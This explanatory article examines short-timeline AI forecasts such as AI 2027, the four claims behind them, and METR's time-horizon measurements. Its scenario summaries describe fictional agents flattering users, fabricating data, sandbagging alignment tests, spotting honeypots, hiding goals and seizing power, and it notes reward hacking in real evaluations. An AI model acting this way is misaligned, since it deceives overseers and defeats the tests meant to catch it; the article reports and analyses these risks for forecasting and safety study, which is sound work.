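# Short-timeline scenarios for AI agents in which competition outpaces safety testing

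## AI agents, safety testing and the four claims behind the scenarios

Short-timeline scenarios are forecasts in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, while the companies building them move too fast to learn whether they are safe. The best known is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Others are mathematical models or warnings from AI companies. Nearly all rest on the same four-step argument, and people who accept one step often reject another.

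The scenarios concern AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents use tools such as a web browser or a command line and act on the results, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI's use inside Anthropic up to May 2026, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of computing jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would have taken a person two to three days.

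By December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading developers. By Anthropic's count, they wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. They are less reliable at deciding what is worth doing, and Anthropic still saw large gaps there in the spring.

Four American companies make most of these agents: Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini) and SpaceX (which since February 2026 has included xAI, the maker of Grok). Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are some months behind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put that gap at about seven months in August, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The front-running developer's lead is the amount of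 time it is ahead of its nearest rival, and much of what follows depends on how developers use that time.

### How developers make and test a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a large neural network. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the network predicts the next word well across something like the whole internet. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any author, but it has no steady purpose. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and a written specification of how it should behave.

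The next stage, reinforcement learning, does the most to turn a text predictor into an agent. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers repeat this over huge numbers of tasks, many of which are long and require tools.

Once a model is good enough to be useful, its developer usually starts using it in-house, which is called internal deployment. Public release follows, sometimes weeks later.

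Safety testing checks, before a model is used or released, what harm it could do and whether it behaves as intended. Testers might check whether it can break into computer systems, or stage a situation in which lying would help it reach a goal. They can run these tests on unfinished versions, before internal deployment or before release, and the public generally learns the results at release, in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, six weeks after the company began using the model internally on February 24. If the worry is about agents that do AI research, those six weeks matter more than the time after them, because that research happens inside the company.

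Kokotajlo and colleagues also point out that "finishes training" is a loose phrase. Developers keep updating their models and retraining parts of them to patch weaknesses, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Why a model that performs well may still be misaligned

An AI system is aligned when its goals and conduct are what its developers and users intend. High scores in training are weak evidence of alignment. Reinforcement learning acts only on scores, so it strengthens whatever internal process earned them, whether or not the developer intended it.

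Suppose an agent trains on thousands of programming tasks, each with an automatic checker. An agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to satisfy the checker will both pass, and the two may be almost impossible to tell apart throughout training. But when the checker is poor or missing, the second agent will submit code that looks finished and does nothing useful.

*AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to honesty. A trained model might have honesty as a goal in itself, or it might be honest only because honesty has been rewarded so far, or only about matters that graders can check. A developer can write the specification and train on it, but cannot inspect the network afterward to confirm that the training worked. Researchers have made progress since 2025 at reading the internals of neural networks, but not enough to settle questions like this. They therefore mostly study behavior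 and theorize about its causes, and a model that could recognize a test might behave well only because it was being tested.

### The four claims

The argument behind the scenarios runs as follows.

1. AI agents will soon do most AI research.
2. Their work will speed up further progress.
3. Competition will keep developers from using their lead for testing.
4. Tests done in the time left will miss serious misalignment.

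Any of these can be false while the others hold. Agents might automate research without setting off an explosion in capabilities. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, made this distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He was writing in November 2026, a week after the research nonprofit METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how far AI is speeding up that company's research. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.) Davidson took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. His main reason for caution is computing power. Testing ideas takes experiments, which need chips, so even a laboratory with a million tireless researchers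 could be held up by a shortage of chips. Even then, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. "Speed up further progress" can therefore mean a faster but steady pace or, in a much stronger reading, that each gain brings the next one sooner.

Research may also never become fully automated on this schedule. Anthropic describes one future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because a great researcher's judgment doesn't come from more data and computation, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. It believes the evidence points to a future in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. It also takes seriously recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Because Anthropic sells these systems,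 it has reasons to believe in their promise, so its view that a stall is unlikely deserves somewhat less weight.

Even if AI automates research and speeds it up, developers could still stop to test. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown, that start from roughly the same premises. A front-runner with a long enough lead could test for months without any agreement with other developers.

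The claim about testing assumes both that a model is seriously misaligned and that rushed testing misses it. A developer that tests too little might be lucky and release an aligned model anyway. Anthropic leaves this open even for recursive self-improvement: the models might be aligned and capable enough to solve problems their makers could not, or the rare faults in today's models might compound as each generation builds the next.

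So short timelines alone do not entail disaster. If, for illustration, someone gives each claim a 70% chance assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Each chance is conditional because the claims depend on one another. If research speeds up, for example, a three-month test means giving up more progress than it used to, and the temptation to skip it grows. Things could also go badly in other ways. Poor tests can miss a dangerous fault even when progress is slow, and Davidson doubts that the world can handle even his steady doubling or tripling of the pace.

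### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones because "most AI research" is too vague to put a date on. Three of these milestones recur throughout the debate.

The easiest milestone to reach is the Automated Coder, or AC. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With an AC, a researcher could describe an experiment in a paragraph of plain English and get back working code and a finished run, but would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth running.

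A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, makes that decision too. A company would choose a SAR over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR differs from an AC in having what AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Given forty ideas and enough chips to try five, a SAR would choose the five at least as well as the best person in the field.

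Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, including work unrelated to AI research. For example, it could draft a merger agreement or design a drug trial that specialists in those fields could not improve.

AC and SAR both depend on a hypothetical choice. No company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an AC, so forecasters need something they can measure as AI progresses.

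### Uplift and the pace of progress

One such quantity is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate for coding uplift at the leading companies was 2x, and he guessed that an AC would correspond to an uplift of about 20x.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures uplift directly in a small pilot. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The pilot had no group working without AI, so this figure is only the gain from one model over another on one task.

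The pace of progress is a different quantity: how fast model capabilities improve overall. It rises much less than uplift does, because research runs on computing power as well as labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

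Doubling labor while holding compute fixed makes software progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. On that split, doubling labor raises the overall pace by only about 23%.

The same calculation can be run backward to estimate how much labor a given speedup requires. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's assessment as implying that AI has raised Anthropic's overall pace 1.7-fold. With research compute fixed, that would take nearly five times the labor. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli points out that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more compute, in which case AI would account for less of the speedup. Still, a 1.7-fold increase in overall pace is a much larger claim than staff working 1.7 times as fast.

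It is just as easy to overestimate how much AI is speeding up AI progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was lower, and even a true 4x would not have meant that AI was improving four times as fast. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" only if capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

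### Medians and modes

A forecast date for any of these milestones summarizes a range of probabilities with a single figure, such as the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, and the mode is the single most likely year. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the remaining 43% to later years or never, their mode is 2027 but their median falls in 2030, since only 47% of the probability lies before that year. AI forecasts are usually lopsided in this way because a milestone can come only a little earlier than expected but may come decades later.

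The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the single most likely year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (roughly TED-AI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, these medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, then compared the old mode with the output of a new model that used median assumptions, which made Kokotajlo's forecast appear to have changed much more than it had. His median had moved later by about two and a half years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the comparison and acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

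It has since moved most of the way back. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all expected a SAR at some point in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down in any substantial way, so their estimates cover how soon the technology could arrive, not whether developers will stop to test it.

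## What the published scenarios describe

*AI 2027* rests on all four claims, and its plot shows how they fit together. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, and with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. The group started from the present and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that they wrote the scenario because plenty of people said AI might take over but weren't working out what that would look like.

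AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in 2027, the year its authors considered most likely and Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began. They have more confidence in the scenario up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI-driven research begins to change those trends, and the authors thought it plausible that events would unfold up to about five times slower or faster than described.

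### Agent-1, Agent-2 and the theft

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain bets on AI that speeds up AI research, and the authors give each generation of its agents a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run but excludes gains from buying more chips. Since the authors attribute about half of AI progress to chips, overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier.

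| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best agent | Research multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 2.5x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x | about 5x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | about 25x |

OpenBrain's researchers test whether Agent-1 follows its written specification. They find it often tells people what they want to hear and, in a few staged situations, hides evidence that it failed a task. It would also be useful to a hacker or to a terrorist designing a biological weapon. The company assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, and releases it. The tests don't show whether the model is deeply committed to honesty or honest only where graders can check, so nobody has to override a warning at this stage.

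Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. It is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. OpenBrain retrains it every day on fresh data, so test results quickly go out of date. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team has no comparable evidence about whether it would try.

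OpenBrain responds by keeping Agent-2 from the public. The company gives up little by this apparent caution, since it wanted the model for its own research anyway. It continues the in-house use that drives the acceleration.

In February, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that encode everything a model has learned. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. In the scenario, the thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and take roughly 4% of the file from each, in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 monitoring network traffic detects the transfer too late to stop it. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. From then on, whenever someone at OpenBrain proposes stopping, others can cite competition from DeepCent as a reason to continue.

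### Agent-3 and the months of testing

By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies have helped OpenBrain make two large algorithmic advances. The first is a training loop in which a model spends a lot of computation on a problem, OpenBrain keeps the best answers, and a new model learns to reach them quickly. The second lets the model carry its reasoning forward in internal vectors instead of writing it down in words, as earlier models had to. AI 2027 estimates that the vectors could carry over a thousand times more information than a word fragment, which carries about 17 bits.

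The second advance makes the model better at long problems, but people can no longer read its reasoning, which was the safety team's easiest source of evidence. According to the paper, the story would be different in important ways, and more hopeful, if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in English that mostly reflected their actual thinking.

With both advances, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because more coding doesn't provide the chips for experiments or the judgment about which ones to run.

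OpenBrain's safety team spends months testing Agent-3, and this is the most thorough testing in the story. The team sets up honeypots, which are situations where the model appears able to misbehave easily without being observed. It also asks the model the same question twice, wiping its memory in between, and compares the answers. Finally, it builds deliberately misaligned models to see whether OpenBrain's training methods would fix them, and the methods fail on the worst cases.

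In the scenario AI 2027, a model called Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can easily check the answers. On philosophical or political questions, it still tells users what they want to hear. Early in training, it sometimes fabricates data. This becomes rarer, but the team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

OpenBrain goes ahead because the results are ambiguous and its managers put the burden of proof on the doubters, reasoning that their methods seem to work well enough in practice. If they had instead required proof that the methods work, the same results would have been grounds for stopping.

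Outside testers get much less time. OpenBrain gives a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to external evaluators a week before its public release in July. One of them trains it further on publicly available data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs in how to make them. OpenBrain releases it anyway, arguing that its safeguards are very hard to get around while the model stays on the company's servers. OpenBrain had also promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the institute sees neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 in advance.

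### Agent-4 and the committee's decision

By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's computing power, is two months behind.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is seriously misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it comes to treat nearly everything other than success as a constraint, as a profit-minded executive might treat regulations. It does most of its work as instructed while planning to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to itself. *AI 2027* presents this as a best guess on a question where researchers have no consensus.

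OpenBrain has handed much of the testing to Agent-3. The honeypots are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so Agent-4 recognizes them and behaves. The testing still turns up some evidence of misalignment. When testers add random noise to Agent-4's network, it does better on some alignment tasks, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes, which are detectors trained to recognize particular kinds of thought inside a network, keep flagging deception and AI takeover. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models also suggest that OpenBrain's methods would fail to detect or remove scheming.

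This evidence is inconclusive, because probes give false alarms and a method's inability to detect scheming doesn't show that scheming is present. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. Executives are interested, but they decide that circumstantial evidence doesn't justify giving up a two-month lead.

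The tests in *AI 2027* give good reasons to suspect misalignment but don't prove it, and the people in charge have decided that only proof would justify stopping. The fourth claim therefore depends on the third more than the list suggests.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Researchers urge it to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while their opponents repeat that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive offers a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and better monitoring.

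The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The extra training removes the warning signs but not the misalignment, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals. The American and Chinese systems later make a deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts how Agent-4's copies communicate, and its researchers catch the model lying and shut it down. They build a safer line of models that reason in readable English, while the government pools other American companies' chips to protect the lead. Humans stay in control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

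The authors first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and looked for the most likely way humans could keep control. They prefer the committee's choice in the slowdown ending but don't recommend that ending as a plan. Human survival in the story therefore depends on whether the leading developer will use its lead to slow down and work on safety.

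### Three other scenarios

Kokotajlo's first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), barely depends on the four claims. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, paying considerable attention to AI propaganda and censorship, and stops before AI takes over AI research. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, it anticipated models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. That record is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but it is weaker evidence for the 2027 chapters of his later scenario, which have to predict the effects of self-reinforcing growth rather than mostly steady growth.

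*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues mainly for the first two claims. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was strikingly plausible by 2027. He argued that huge numbers of automated researchers could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He treated the outcomes described in the third and fourth claims as dangers to avert. He thought alignment was solvable but could go badly wrong in a rapid takeoff, and he wanted the United States to build a large lead over China partly to have time for safety work.

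Aschenbrenner expected a large lead to give its owner room for caution. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only a small lead, and its executives are unwilling to lose even a month of it. The two accounts differ over what a lead is for, but both can be right because they describe leads of different sizes.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a short story by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, depends on all four claims. A fictional company called OpenEye automates its research with a model called U3, which hides its real aims from the people testing it. The company keeps going because of competition from its rivals, and U3 eventually uses engineered pathogens against humanity. The story came out two months before *AI 2027* and resembles its race ending. The resemblance adds little independent support because both come from the same small community of researchers and rely on much the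 same theory of how training goes wrong.

### How the authors grade their own scenario

*AI 2027* includes numbers and dates, so its predictions can be scored. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the first attempt in February 2026. It found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group preferred to average within categories first because seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concern computing power. A simple mean of all fifteen is 75%.

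Some progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The group also found that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, closer than the three to nine months it had expected. That makes the third claim more plausible, because OpenBrain wouldn't stop even with a lead of several months over its American rivals.

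In August Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the sixteen months since publication would have covered twelve months of the story. They judged the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, to be very accurate, and the next chapter, on China, to be less accurate. There, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects and sends most new chips to a single secure site. Lifland and colleagues thought they would have heard about any such moves by August. Their estimates of how far China trails and how much computing power it has still looked reasonable.

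Three months later, the same group judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speedup from these figures. The result surprised them because even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

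The two verdicts are mostly compatible because they are based on different measures. The August figure is an average across revenue, company valuations, computing power, benchmark scores and more, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Agents could be less capable than the scenario described for this date and still speed up research more than the authors expected from agents at that level.

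That only partly resolves the tension, because the August average included an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and that was one of the predictions furthest behind schedule. Part of the shortfall came from a correction to the starting point. AI Futures Project said it had published the scenario before METR's study, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025, which it said arguably made the grading too harsh. Even allowing for that, the group's grading on this measure went from well behind schedule to well ahead in three months, largely because of one assessment of one company.

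The size of the lead is also uncertain. The scenario attributes half of progress to algorithms, so a 1.7x overall pace corresponds to a research multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level around January 2027, which suggests a lead of two or three months. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. At 1.3x, even if AI caused all of the speedup, the multiplier would be only 1.6, which OpenBrain reaches during 2026, so reality would be behind the scenario.

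The November verdict is a reasonable central estimate with a wide range around it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the group's revision but gave slightly less than even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small change in its acceleration can shift the dates substantially.

### Can a detailed story be likely?

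Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, yet readers often find the detailed version more convincing. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In a famous experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general:

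P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

The probability of a long scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Ten steps at 80% each have only about an 11% chance of all happening. A reader who finds the theft, the leaked memo and the committee each believable could easily think the whole sequence is much more likely than that.

The writing method has a related weakness, because delays are lopsided in the same way as forecast dates. If each of ten steps most often takes one month but takes two on average, a story that gives every step its most likely length finishes in ten months, whereas the average total is twenty. Repeatedly asking "what would happen next" therefore tends to produce a story that moves faster than average. The authors could check the story against separate quantitative forecasts, and they considered the pace within 2027 roughly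 their median.

*AI 2027* describes its scenario as one of many possible futures and does not defend it as probable. Its authors value concreteness because it exposes questions that vaguer forecasts skip and lets others check years later who was right. They also use the scenario to forecast, by writing a detailed trajectory, later measuring how fast reality is moving along it, and adjusting their forecast. The China chapter, for example, has the government merging its AI companies from mid-2026. That forecast failed, whereas a vaguer one, such as "China will take AI more seriously", could hardly have failed.

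This is a good defense of writing scenarios, but it doesn't answer the objection. Being checkable doesn't make a scenario more probable, and a grade published in 2026 doesn't help a reader who overestimates that probability in April 2025.

A better answer is that most of the details don't affect the conclusion. A close American rival would be enough for competition to discourage testing, even if nobody stole Agent-2. The leak to the newspaper isn't necessary either. The chance of disaster is the combined probability of every route to it, and *AI 2027* describes only one. Most of those routes require something like the four claims, so a skeptic should multiply the probabilities of those claims and leave out the plot points.

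The grades so far mainly concern the first two claims. They cover 2025 and part of 2026, the period of the scenario based on extending trends, and measure things like revenue, chips and benchmark scores. An accurate revenue forecast provides little evidence about whether a model would hide its goals from testers, or whether executives would shelve it on suspicion alone. Both questions become critical in the scenario in September and October 2027.

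## The length of task an AI agent can complete

To do most AI research, agents would have to complete long tasks as well as short ones. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

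### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a function to a specification or to train a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and people and agents attempt it under the same rules.

METR measures how long tasks take by paying professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete them while being timed. Typically about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

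An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. METR estimates α and β from the agent's results. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, which gives:

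80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

At task lengths near its 50% horizon, an agent may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on an earlier version of the tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning GPT-5 on tasks it failed would therefore help with only some of them.

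The tasks are also unlike most office work, because everything the agent needs to know is in the instructions. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. Each task also has to be a single, connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

### How fast the horizon has grown

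METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double, with confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

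METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the 196-day figure in the last column combines old measurements of those models with new ones. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

The change from 165 days to 131 shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The two calculations used mostly the same models, but on the new tasks two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new collection is better but acknowledges that its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

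Part of the recent growth may also have been unusually easy. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o's in 2024 was about 6, so the trends since 2023 and since 2024 both include this easy stretch.

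But growth stayed fast afterward. METR put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 320 minutes. Both are above the easy range. The increase amounts to a doubling about every 113 days, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that this already looked much too low by March, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

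On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a statistical method that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to a note METR published later that month (METR, 2026). On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its figures and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

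### From twelve hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, agents would reach one month in June 2027, about 498 days after February 2026. If it doubles every 196 days, they would reach it in February 2028, after about 745 days. At the rate since 2024, they would reach it in January 2027.

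The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 affects the date more than the choice between the two slower rates does. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the low end of its confidence interval moves the date to November 2027, while starting from the high end moves it to about the end of July 2026, which has already passed. Forecasters who use this kind of extrapolation to date the Automated Coder face the same uncertainty.

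Forecasts also depend on which rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January release, puts the recent rate at one doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which AI companies could expand very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, expanding it further becomes as expensive as expanding any other kind of training, so the essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even if doublings then took seven months again, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

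However, an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going, so a longer task need not be much harder for it than a shorter one. Past some level of skill, each doubling of task length could then come sooner than the last. Greenblatt believes this has already happened for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, as he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

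### Why the latest measurements are so uncertain

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best agents. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them. If an agent completes most of the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is close to or beyond the longest ones. METR then has to infer that length from a handful of failures, which is why Opus 4.6's confidence interval is so wide.

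Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the tasks alike raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the date when agents reach a one-month horizon by about five months.

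ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the times it recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

METR says that the trends in time horizon at 50% and 80% success are very similar, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had recently diverged. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was far above the trend, while its 80% horizon was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. This suggests that some of the jump at 50% was noise, because the 80% horizon depends more on shorter tasks, and METR has many more of those.

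Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which is called reward hacking and is a safety problem in its own right. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to find suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. Because there are so few long tasks, changing the verdict on two or three of them can change an estimate considerably. Even work that passes without reward hacking may not be usable. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic scores.

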